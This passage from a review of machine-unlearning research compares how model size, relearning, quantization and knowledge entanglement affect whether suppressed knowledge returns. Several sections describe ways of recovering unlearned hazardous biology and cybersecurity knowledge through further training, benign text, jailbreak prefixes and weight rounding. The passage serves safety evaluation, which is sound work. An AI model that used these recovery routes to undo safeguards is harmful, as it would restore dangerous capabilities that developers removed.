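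*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), a study of vision-language models, found that the larger model did keep more. The study started from the problem that earlier benchmarks had too little training data for models to learn the invented people properly. That leaves little to unlearn, as Borisiuk and colleagues found with their smaller Llama models. The benchmark by Kwon and colleagues has only 20 people but 100 questions about each, along with pictures in varied poses, clothes and settings. Most of the questions name the person, because the study found that models learn badly from questions that only show a face.

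They fine-tuned the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, which then gave the exact detail for 91.5% and 96.4% of the questions. Next they unlearned a fifth of the people with five methods. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The table gives the percentage of exact answers to questions that name the person:

| Method | Forgotten people, 7B | Forgotten people, 13B | Retained people, 7B | Retained people, 13B |
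|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27 | 40 | 57 | 68 |
| Gradient difference | 29 | 41 | 75 | 78 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27 | 40 | 57 | 68 |
| DPO | 42 | 45 | 71 | 65 |
| NPO | 22 | 36 | 50 | 63 |

The 13B model had higher residual recall with every method. It started five points higher, but that is too little to explain most of these gaps. With every method except DPO, however, it also had higher recall about the people it was supposed to keep. Kwon and colleagues used the same learning rate and five passes through the data for both sizes, and these results would be expected if those settings simply changed the larger model less.

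A rough calculation supports this reading, using the recall scores before unlearning, which cover all 20 people, as the baseline. With NPO, the 7B model lost about 0.59 points of recall on the details it was meant to keep for each point it lost on the unwanted details, and the 13B model lost about 0.55. For gradient ascent, the figures are 0.54 and 0.50. The larger model's two losses were in similar proportion to the smaller model's, but both were smaller. Training it for longer, until it too remembered only 22% of the unwanted details, would show whether it was really more resistant or had just undergone weaker unlearning.

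Kwon and colleagues also ranked each true answer among all the values in their data (such as every job or every address) by how probable the model found it. A score of 100 means the true answer came first, and random ranking would average 50. After NPO, the 7B model scored 52 and the 13B model 50, so by this measure the larger model kept no more than the smaller one.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the size effect comes from redundancy. A larger model would store information in more places, so erasing one person would be harder but general abilities would be better protected from the damage. On MMBench, a test of general skill with images and text, the 7B model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points after unlearning, while the 13B model lost between 0.3 and 0.7. This fits the idea, but the researchers inferred redundancy from such scores and did not measure it. They did trace which layers of a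 model recall a person, by disturbing the input and then restoring the model's internal states piece by piece, but they used this technique to compare benchmarks rather than model sizes. Measuring redundancy would mean disabling parts of both models and recording how often a fact survives. Without that measurement, a weaker effect of the same training settings on the larger model explains the scores equally well.

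### Opposite results from the same models

Sun and colleagues used the same methods to unlearn invented people from the same two LLaVA models and got the opposite result. After NPO, the 7B model still answered 99% of the questions about the forgotten people's details, and the 13B model answered 68%. After gradient ascent, the figures were 98% and 55%. The 13B model's recall of the retained people's details also fell, to 84% after NPO and 66% after gradient ascent, while the 7B model's stayed near 100%. Sun and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, one example at a time, while Kwon and colleagues made five passes in batches of 64. The effect of size on these methods evidently depends on such training settings.

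Sun and colleagues' benchmark mainly tests whether a person remains identifiable after a model stops answering direct questions. It has 60 invented people with face pictures, fingerprints, documents and relationships to one another. Attribute questions ask for a detail about a given person, and identity questions ask who a detail, record or picture belongs to. Reconstruction questions require combining clues, for example to name a person's friend. Binding questions ask whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, and the correct answer is always yes. Before learning about any of these people, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions, so Sun and colleagues draw no conclusions from its binding scores.

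For their comparison of sizes, they used a method that updates only those parameters in the language part of a model that matter most to the forget set. The table shows the percentage of questions answered after they unlearned five people. The original model's score, from before it learned about anyone, is in brackets:

| Model | Attributes, forgotten people | Identity, forgotten people | Reconstruction, forgotten people | Attributes, retained people |
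|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 (13) | 12 (29) | 13 (62) | 94 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42 (10) | 22 (30) | 31 (67) | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40 (15) | 41 (27) | 47 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45 (10) | 49 (21) | 76 (24) | 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 (8) | 20 (14) | 33 (29) | 64 |

(The table leaves out one bracketed score for Qwen3-VL-2B because the published figures for it conflict.)

The 7B and 13B LLaVA models both scored 42.38% on attribute questions (89 of 210) and kept almost the same share of the retained people's details. The 13B model answered 24 of 110 identity questions and 14 of 45 reconstruction questions, while the 7B model answered 13 and 6. At first sight, the larger model seems to leak more through indirect questions after the same amount of direct forgetting.

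However, the equal attribute scores look like a coincidence. When Sun and colleagues unlearned one person instead of five, the 7B model answered 12 of 42 attribute questions and the 13B model answered 29. When they unlearned five people but updated the vision part of the models instead, the 7B model scored 26% and the 13B model 60%. Updating both parts reversed the order on identity questions, where the 7B model scored 19% and the 13B model 13%.

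The scores in brackets give further reason to doubt the extra leakage. Before learning anything about these people, each LLaVA model correctly answered about 30% of the identity questions and more than 60% of the reconstruction questions. Some of the documents show the person's name, and the scoring accepts any reply that contains the right answer, so a model can succeed without remembering anyone. After unlearning, both models scored well below their starting points. The 13B model's higher scores may therefore mean that unlearning harmed its ability to read a document or reason about a relationship less. The proper comparison would be with a model that had learned only the other 55 people. Sun and colleagues trained such models as the reference for NPO, but they don't report the models' scores.

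The Qwen3-VL models don't follow either LLaVA pattern. The 4B model kept the most information about the forgotten people and the 8B model the least, with the 2B model in between. Recall of the retained people's details followed the same order, at 94% for the 4B model, 79% for the 2B and 64% for the 8B. The 8B model came close to its original scores on all three kinds of question, so it forgot the five people fairly thoroughly, but it also lost about a third of the retained people's details. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, the largest model had the highest utility.

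Sun and colleagues conclude that model size changes the balance between forgetting and damage, but that the direction of the change differs between families. They used the same learning rate and a single pass for every model, so much of the variation may come from how strongly each model responded to those settings. Training every model to the same level of forgetting, as MASC does, would remove that source of variation, provided the experimenter also recorded how many steps each size needed and how much it lost of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

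## Recovering knowledge by further training

The size comparisons so far mostly measured what a model still answers after unlearning. They provide little evidence about the other kind of resistance, which is the effort needed to restore lost answers. The most direct measure of that effort is the amount of further training required. This amount should be large if the knowledge is gone and small if unlearning only suppressed it, but what counts as large depends on the size of the model.

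### Why prompting can miss stored knowledge

A prompt changes only the model's input. If unlearning leaves a fact in the weights but breaks its link to the output, there may be no prompt that retrieves it. Further training can repair the link because it changes the weights.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how far the two tests can diverge. They used gradient ascent to put Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, through 100 unlearning requests in a row. The forget sets were abstracts of scientific papers and computer code. They then tried several ways of getting the material back:

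| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 78.9% |
| Unlearned model, no attempt | 0.00% |
| Reworded inputs | 0.03% |
| A "jailbreak" text placed before the input | 0.03% |
| Five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Weights rounded to four bits | 0.00% |
| Further training on the forget set | 78.2% |

A tester who had only used prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also reports that relearning was "substantially more aggressive" than prompt-based attacks, in tests of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors.

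The Yi-6B result needs careful interpretation because the 100 requests had severely damaged the model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same treatment cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2% and the score on school mathematics problems from 39.6% to zero. A model in that state can't respond sensibly to any prompt, so the prompts didn't fail only on the forgotten texts. Further training repaired the whole model, which must account for some of the rise to 78.2%.

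### A control of the same size

Unlike prompting, relearning can teach a model new knowledge as well as recover what it retained. The experimenter therefore has to give the same further training to a control model of the same size that never saw the forget set.

Comparing unlearned models with controls that never had the knowledge can reverse their apparent ranking. In the earlier invented example, the small model needed 50 examples to regain its knowledge and the large one needed 30. Suppose the small control needs 200 examples and the large control needs 60. The small unlearned model then needed 75% fewer examples than its control, and the large one needed 50% fewer, so the small model had kept more knowledge even though the large one relearned faster.

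*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes such a control for TOFU, a model trained only on the retain set. Its results also show that a badly chosen test can easily mislead. With one optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), further training restored nothing in any model, and even the control learned nothing from it. Another optimiser ruined the general ability of every model. Neither result shows how well the models had unlearned. The choice of text also mattered, as training on the forgotten examples brought back far more than training on paraphrases or other substitutes.

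Deeb and Roger's method avoids the teaching problem in another way, by testing the model on facts that are not in the training text. A control is still useful when comparing model sizes, because a larger model may be better at guessing.

A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the same way and tested them on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with its adaptive variant. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Xu and colleagues found the same with Yi-6B. When they raised the learning rate for unlearning, relearning raised forget-set accuracy to only 2.1%, and retain-set accuracy also stayed low, at 1.8%. If a large model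 seems harder to restore than a small one, the experimenter should first check that the large model still works.

### How little text is enough

A model can relearn forgotten material from text that doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, an early study of this effect, Hu, Fu and colleagues found that light fine-tuning on seemingly harmless text could "jog" a model's memory. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure between the harmless and forgotten texts matters more than a shared topic.

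Xu and colleagues measured how the source and the amount of text affect recovery in the wrecked Yi-6B model. The amounts in this table are shares of the size of the forget set, and the scores are accuracy on the forget set:

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
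| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored slightly more accuracy than training on ten times as much unrelated text. The gain from unrelated text, shown in the last column, is more surprising because such text can't teach a model the contents of particular abstracts. Either the abstracts were still in the weights, or much of the accuracy score reflects a general ability to predict scientific prose and code, which any text would help to repair. Xu and colleagues compare the relearned model only with the original, not with a model that never saw the abstracts, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

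*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why recovery is so quick. It splits a model's hidden representations into components, ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent on cybersecurity text mostly changed a few dominant components, and relearning restored those first. The pattern was the same with only a quarter of the forget set. The study also covers Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but all three models are about the same size, so whether unlearning is concentrated in fewer components in larger models remains an open question. Comparing two models of different sizes from the same family could settle it.

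### Relearning at different model sizes

Studies of relearning rarely vary model size, and those that do seldom have the controls needed for a comparison. The best evidence comes from Rathi and Radford (2026). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mainly studies how to prevent a model from learning something, and includes unlearning as the rival approach.

They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. Medicine was the unwanted subject and biology a neighbouring one that the models should keep. Medicine served as a stand-in because models this small show no measurable dangerous abilities. For each size, they trained a normal model and three filtered ones:

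- **Document filtering** drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- **Loss masking** keeps the documents but doesn't train the model to predict the medical tokens in them.
- **Token removal** also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford then used RMU to unlearn medicine in the normal models. They fine-tuned all the unlearned and filtered models on medical research papers until each one predicted medical text as well as the normal model of its size. They tuned the learning rate to make this as fast as possible, which guards against mistaking the effect of a badly chosen rate for resistance.

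The table sets their results beside the other evidence across sizes:

| Study | Sizes | Treatment | Measure | Direction as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B, one design | Unlearning with RMU | Training needed to match the normal model, as a share of pretraining compute | Falls fastest |
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B, one design | Filtering the pretraining data | Same | Falls more slowly |
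| Xu and colleagues | 3B to 14B, mixed families | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | Accuracy after relearning | No clear trend |

The shares would fall with model size even if every model needed the same amount of medical text to recover, because the larger models were pretrained on more text. Rathi and Radford gave each model the amount of pretraining text that makes best use of its computing budget, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it was pretrained on about 30 times as much text. The same number of medical tokens would therefore be about one-thirtieth as large a share of its pretraining.

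Comparing treatments at one size avoids this problem because the models then have the same pretraining compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned one, the model with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one with token removal 13 times as many. The unlearned model had started with the highest prediction loss on medical text, three times that of the token-removal model, but most of that loss disappeared within a few steps.

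The size of the unlearned model's head start therefore depends on which filtered model serves as the control. Document filtering is a poor choice because many documents that the classifier passes contain some medical text. At the largest size, the document-filtered model was about as good at medical text as a normal model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, while the token-removal model was only as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Token removal therefore comes closest to a model that never saw the material, although its classifier made mistakes too. A thirteenfold head start over that model is strong evidence that RMU had suppressed medical knowledge rather than removed it.

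The gap between unlearned and filtered models also widened with size. Rathi and Radford conclude that unlearning loses its robustness faster than filtering does as models grow. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that suppressed knowledge is easier to restore in larger models, but two features of the study's design could widen the gap by themselves.

The gap between filtered and unlearned models may widen with size partly because each model had to match the normal model of its own size, and larger normal models know more medicine. A filtered model has to learn all of that from scratch, so its task grows with size, while an unlearned model may only have to undo the effect of RMU. The gap would then widen even if RMU had left all the medical knowledge in place at every size. Setting the same target loss for all sizes would help show how much of the widening comes from the choice of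 target.

The other is the strength of the unlearning. RMU changed parts of three layers in every model, which is 43% of the 7 layers in the smallest model but only 9% of the 32 in the largest. RMU's constant c was also 20 for every model, whatever the size of the model's representations. Rathi and Radford continued the unlearning well past the point where the forget loss levelled off, so more steps would probably not have made up the difference, but changing the same share of layers at each size might have.

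A developer who applies the usual unlearning method to a larger model would face the widening gap whatever its cause. But the result may not show an effect of model size itself, because the unlearning may not have been equally strong at every size. The comparisons of residual recall have the same weakness.

The results of Xu and colleagues are harder to interpret. They applied gradient ascent to models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. Relearning brought accuracy on the forget set back to between 73% and 80% at every size when learning rates were low, but never above 5% when they were high, because the models had collapsed. At the lowest rate, unlearning reduced accuracy to 0.1% in an 8B Llama model but only to 75.2% in the 14B Qwen model. The larger model had forgotten little, so its recovery to 77.2% is not evidence about relearning. Because the two models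 come from different families, the difference in how much they forgot can't be attributed to size.

*BLADE* (2026) also tests relearning on TOFU with models of one and three billion parameters, and reports that both its own method and a competing one are vulnerable to it. It trains each model for one pass through the forget set and records the percentage fall in a combined score. This measures how much knowledge returns after a fixed amount of training, rather than how much training a full recovery takes.

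None of the studies covered here unlearned the same facts to the same degree in several sizes of one model family and then measured relearning against a control at each size. Results on recovery by prompting can't substitute for such a test. When Shah and colleagues put persuasively worded questions to four unlearned models of different sizes, the trend with size depended on the subject matter and the unlearning method.

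### Models that never learned the material

Filtered models also help in judging how much further training a model should need to relearn knowledge that has really been removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the data. In the strictest version, they used a list of key terms to remove 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

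The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards they applied after training, including circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. If an unlearned model of this size regains its knowledge after 100 steps, the unlearning almost certainly hadn't removed it.

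All of these models are the same size, so they provide a reference point but can't show a trend with size. The test also had little room to show recovery, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it correctly answered about 50% of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and guessing gives 25%.

The tenfold advantage is much bigger than the 1.5-fold advantage that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. The larger models in *Deep Ignorance* might explain this, since the gap between filtering and unlearning grew with size in Rathi and Radford's experiment. But O'Brien and colleagues also filtered more aggressively, preferring to lose harmless documents rather than let harmful ones through. They also studied a different subject, used different safeguards and tested models with questions instead of measuring prediction loss. Any of these differences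 could matter more than the extra five billion parameters.

Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford delayed it until 40% of the way through training, it became about ten times less effective. A developer who receives a deletion request for a finished model can't use filtering without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous text in the prompt, for example from a search tool, and that none of the defences they tested withstood such text combined with further training.

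### Unlearning methods that aim to resist relearning

Since filtering is impractical for a finished model, researchers have tried to make unlearning more durable. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting, so that the first steps of relearning should have little effect. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested NPO with this addition, and accuracy on the forgotten facts still rose to 58% after relearning.

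The same study proposes its own method, JensUn, and tests it much as Deeb and Roger suggest. After unlearning five topics, the model received further training on two of them and answered questions about the other three. It got 3 of 60 right after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The study fairly concludes that relearning recovers little beyond the facts supplied, but the score tripled between 200 and 1,000 steps, so a shorter test would have made the method look better than it is.

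Xu and colleagues found one combination that seemed to last without ruining the model. It uses gradient ascent with a retain loss and updates only the most influential weights. In Yi-6B, it cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They describe the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is needed because this relearning used none of the forget set, which in their own comparison restored knowledge far faster than any other text.

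A more drastic approach is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses an unlearned model as the teacher and starts the student from random weights. The teacher may still hold suppressed knowledge, but if its outputs no longer express that knowledge, the student has little opportunity to learn it. The student resisted relearning much better than the teacher. Rathi and Radford note that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data.

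Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the study also tests a compromise called UNDO. It mixes the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trains the noisy model to imitate the unlearned one. A mixing coefficient, α, sets the proportion of noise, from 0 (weights unchanged) to 1 (weights entirely replaced). Training stops once the noisy model has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. More noise increased resistance but took proportionally more computation to repair. An α of 0.2 was enough for a noticeable difference when the target was a language, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

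The difference between the two targets suggests that no single value of α will suit every kind of knowledge, and the right value may also depend on model size. If larger models store a fact in more places, as Kwon and colleagues suggest, they might need more noise to lose it. Since repairing a larger model also takes more compute, the compute needed for durable unlearning could then grow faster than model size. An experimenter could test this by finding, at several model sizes, the smallest α that makes relearning as slow as it is in a filtered model.

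Developers can also prepare for deletion during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into parameters that a developer can later remove.

### Rounding the weights

Suppressed knowledge can also return without further training when a developer quantizes the model, which means rounding its weights. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so quantization cancels the change. If this happens to enough weights, the model behaves much as it did before unlearning.

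The evidence is mixed even at a fixed size. Rounding undid much of the effect of a single round of SimNPO in the Harry Potter model that Di Gennaro and colleagues tested, but it restored nothing in Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent. The difference fits the explanation above, because the gradient ascent probably moved the weights much further.

Neither experiment varied model size, but there is reason to expect it to matter. Experimenters often use lower learning rates for larger models, as Krishnan and colleagues did, and smaller updates are more likely to be lost in rounding. Unlearning could therefore be less durable in a large model simply because its weights moved less. Measuring how far the weights move at each size, and recall before and after rounding, would show whether this is the cause.

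## Whether entangled knowledge is harder to remove

Model size may affect unlearning indirectly, by changing how entangled a model's knowledge is. If the same weights store a fact and many others, an update that removes the fact will probably disturb the others too, and an update small enough to leave the others intact may not remove it. A larger model could have more of this sharing or less. But it is unclear whether entanglement makes unlearning harder, and the evidence depends on which kind of entanglement researchers measure. Graph entanglement is based on the text a model learned from, and representational entanglement on the model's internal activity.

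### Connections between the names in a prompt

Shah and colleagues built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about U.S. senators. The first has 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, with 35,922 links between those that appear in the same chapters. The second has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links. They then computed nine measures of how well connected the names in a prompt are. Only one of these, the distance-weighted influence score, predicted recall once their regression took other measures into account:

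score = sum, over the entities named in the prompt, of (number of mentions) × 0.85^(hops)

"Hops" is the number of links between an entity and the nearest anchor, an entity chosen in advance as central to the subject. The Harry Potter anchors are the most prominent characters in Eldan and Russinovich's prompts. The senator anchors are the ten senators the prompts mention most often, plus the most central points in the graph.

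Suppose a prompt mentions Harry Potter twice, and a shopkeeper and a locket, both named in the books, once each. Harry is an anchor, so he is zero hops away. If the shopkeeper is one hop from an anchor and the locket is two, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.7225, or about 3.57. A vaguer prompt about the same event would score zero if it named none of them. The score depends on a prompt's wording, so two questions about the same fact can have very different scores.

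In practice, the score must depend mainly on how many names a prompt contains. Even a name five hops from an anchor adds 0.44, and most entities in the books should be one hop from Harry, since he appears in nearly every chapter. The formula fits badly with a published example, in which changing the framing of a Harry Potter prompt raises its score from 1.37 to 71.2. Each mention adds at most 1, so 71.2 would take at least 72 mentions. Presumably the published scores include some scaling that the formula leaves out.

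### A correlation that changes sign

Shah and colleagues put prompts about both subjects to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, wording some directly and others persuasively. They scored each model's recall for every prompt before and after unlearning, and correlated recall with the distance-weighted score:

| Stage | Correlation between score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
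| After WHP (training on generic replacement answers) | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a KL penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, models recalled more in response to prompts with well-connected names. WHP weakened this relationship, and gradient ascent reversed it. The reversal occurred in all eight combinations of subject and model, and separately for each style of prompt. The reversed relationship is small, accounting for at most 6% of the variation in recall (r²), compared with at most 26% for the original relationship before unlearning.

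If gradient ascent had weakened every answer by the same proportion, the correlation would have shrunk towards zero without becoming negative. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set. Each update aimed at one of those facts would also damage the shared parameters, so the best-connected facts would be damaged most. They suggest that WHP replaces the model's answers but leaves the routes to the facts intact.

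A simpler explanation is that central characters and senators appear more often in the forget set. Gradient ascent would then train on them more often and suppress them more, even if the model stored every fact separately. A forget set in which central and marginal entities appear equally often could test this.

Well-connected facts survived WHP best and gradient ascent worst. Whatever the cause of this reversal, it counts against the simple claim that entangled knowledge is harder to remove. In the regression, a higher score predicted a lower chance of an invented answer before unlearning but a higher chance after gradient ascent, so prompts that lost their correct answers tended to get invented ones.

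These results concern suppression, because a negative correlation with recall can't show that the best-connected facts had left the weights. Shah and colleagues write that gradient ascent "more closely resembles genuine erasure" than WHP does, but they did not test whether further training would restore the lost facts. In a separate experiment, further training brought back nearly everything that Yi-6B had lost to gradient ascent.

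### Rewriting prompts to change their score

A correlation leaves the cause open, so Shah and colleagues also changed the scores directly. For each subject, they took 100 prompts with low scores and 100 with high ones. A language model rewrote them to name more entities or fewer, and a measure of text similarity checked that the meaning had stayed about the same. The figures give factual recall before and after the rewrite, on a scale from 0 to 1:

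| Rewrite | After WHP | After gradient ascent with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring prompts, score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High-scoring prompts, score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes match the direction the correlations predict. Shah and colleagues conclude that entanglement causes the difference in recall. But naming more entities also adds information to the prompt, so the rewrite may supply cues as well as raise the score.

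In one of their published examples, the original prompt reads "Ted Kennedy voted against the bill, citing concerns about cost." The rewrite identifies the bill as the 2003 Medicare prescription drug act, lists three senators who supposedly joined him, and gives privatization and long-term costs as the reasons. One of the three, Paul Wellstone, had died in 2002. The new prompt makes different claims, one of them false, and gives the model several details it would otherwise have to recall. The grading models were told to estimate what share of each response was verifiable, but their instructions included only the response, not the prompt, so a model could raise its grade by repeating facts from the prompt.

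Cues could explain the results for WHP, but not why extra names lowered recall after gradient ascent. The names may have acted as triggers there, because gradient ascent had trained the models away from text full of them. A prompt with many of these names may therefore lead to a garbled or invented answer. A vague prompt avoids the triggers and is also easier to answer truthfully. For example, another of the rewrites says only that several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation, which a model could continue with general remarks about Congress. Neither the cue explanation nor the trigger explanation requires well-connected facts to be stored differently from other facts.

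If the score itself determined recall, rewritten prompts should have about the same recall as unedited prompts with similar scores. They did after WHP, where the two groups had recall of 0.69 and 0.74 for high-scoring prompts and 0.12 and 0.11 for low-scoring ones. This was not the case after gradient ascent. Unedited high-scoring prompts had more recall than low-scoring ones, 0.37 against 0.13, although the overall correlation between score and recall was negative. Prompts rewritten to score high had recall of only 0.04, while those rewritten to score low had 0.62. The rewriting must therefore have changed something else that affects recall.

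The experiment shows that wording has a large effect on what an unlearned model recalls. Because rewriting the prompts didn't change the connections inside the model, the experiment can't measure the effect of those connections. A better control would add equally informative details without raising the score. Changing the model instead of the prompt would test the effect of the connections more directly.

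### Measuring overlap inside a model

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) introduced a score for representational entanglement that compares the model's hidden representations of the forget set and the retain set. The score divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them. The numerator adds each set's average squared distance from its own mean, and the denominator averages the squared distances of the two means from the overall mean.

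Suppose each text's representation is a single number, with the forget texts at 1 and 3 and the retain texts at 7 and 9. Each set has an average squared distance of 1 from its mean, so the numerator is 2. The two means, 2 and 8, are each 3 away from the overall mean of 5, so the denominator is 9 and the score is about 0.22. If the retain texts were at 3 and 5 instead, the numerator would still be 2 but the denominator would be 1. The score would rise to 2 because the sets would be closer together relative to their spread.

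*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* created forget and retain sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores and found that unlearning was harder when scores were higher. Because this design changes which examples the model has to forget, the examples in a highly entangled forget set may also differ in other ways that could affect unlearning, such as how common or typical they are.

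Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the examples and unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment counted as adjacent, and the rest of Wikipedia was the retain set.

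### How selective gradient masking works

To make biology more or less separate from other knowledge, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering*. A language model is a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token. In every layer, the method reserves a small part for biology: here, 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then treats each article in one of three ways:

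1. **Biology articles.** The whole model predicts the text as usual, and training computes the gradients, which say how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. It then sets the gradients to zero for every parameter outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from the article.
2. **A random tenth of the other articles.** Training switches the reserved part off while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model has to learn to manage without it, and the reserved part learns nothing.
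3. **The remaining articles.** Training proceeds normally and may change any parameter.

Gradient routing, an earlier version of the technique, blocked gradients at the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Blocking them there interrupts the error signal as it passes back through the layers, which also distorts the updates to other parameters. Selective masking does less harm to general learning because it computes all the gradients before discarding some.

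Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved part instead of deleting it, and used masking only to produce models with different degrees of separation. One model was trained without masking. The others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. The masked steps came last because spreading even a few of them evenly through training would have separated biology strongly. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb biology from unmasked text too.

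They checked the separation by running 1,024 test texts of each kind through the models and comparing the final-layer representations. The entanglement score and two other distance measures all showed biology moving away from the retain set as the share of masked training grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to a smooth series. Adjacent and retained articles also moved apart, although masking treated them alike. That shift was a quarter to a third as large as the one between biology and the retain set.

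### Collateral damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent combines gradient ascent with a retain loss and multiplies each biology token's loss by p^0.1, where p is the model's probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets about 0.5, so the method gives more weight to tokens the model predicts with high probability. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the retain set and rewards moving the parameters as far as possible from their original values. It never uses the biology articles and relies on the model losing whatever the retain set doesn't protect. RMU pushes the representations of biology text in a random direction.

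Each method ran with four to six combinations of settings and five random seeds. To compare the models at equal forgetting, Wybitul and colleagues looked at how much the retain loss had risen by the time the biology loss was 0.4 above its starting value. A rise of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the ordinary model than in the most separated ones:

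| Method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | 1.3 times, within overlapping errors | Same order of models, within overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the strongest result. The ordinary model suffered more damage than any other at every level of forgetting, and the models fell into the same two clusters as in the separation measurements. The fourfold difference under RMU is between very small amounts, since RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as weight divergence did. Also under RMU, the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated models, although its biology knowledge was still highly entangled. RMU alters layers 5 to 7 of 16, but separation was measured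 at the final layer, so the measurements may have missed the overlap that matters for RMU.

The masking experiment provides better causal evidence than the rewritten prompts because it intervened inside the model. But besides changing entanglement, masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few heads and units, which might make that knowledge easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others. The six models also started from different losses, so a rise of 0.4 may have removed a larger share of the biology knowledge in some than in others. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have altered other properties of the models.

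The study measures collateral damage but does not test whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered. If a model stores biology in a separate part, unlearning may do little harm because it only has to break the links between that part and the output. Such unlearning might also be easy to undo. An experimenter could test this by bringing all six models to the same level of forgetting and measuring how much biology text each needs to recover, with a control for each that never saw biology.

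### Which facts resist, and what else they take with them

Researchers had suspected since early work on unlearning facts about invented people that entanglement spreads damage. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its answers about the world hardly changed. They took the greater damage to more closely related knowledge as a sign of "knowledge entanglement".

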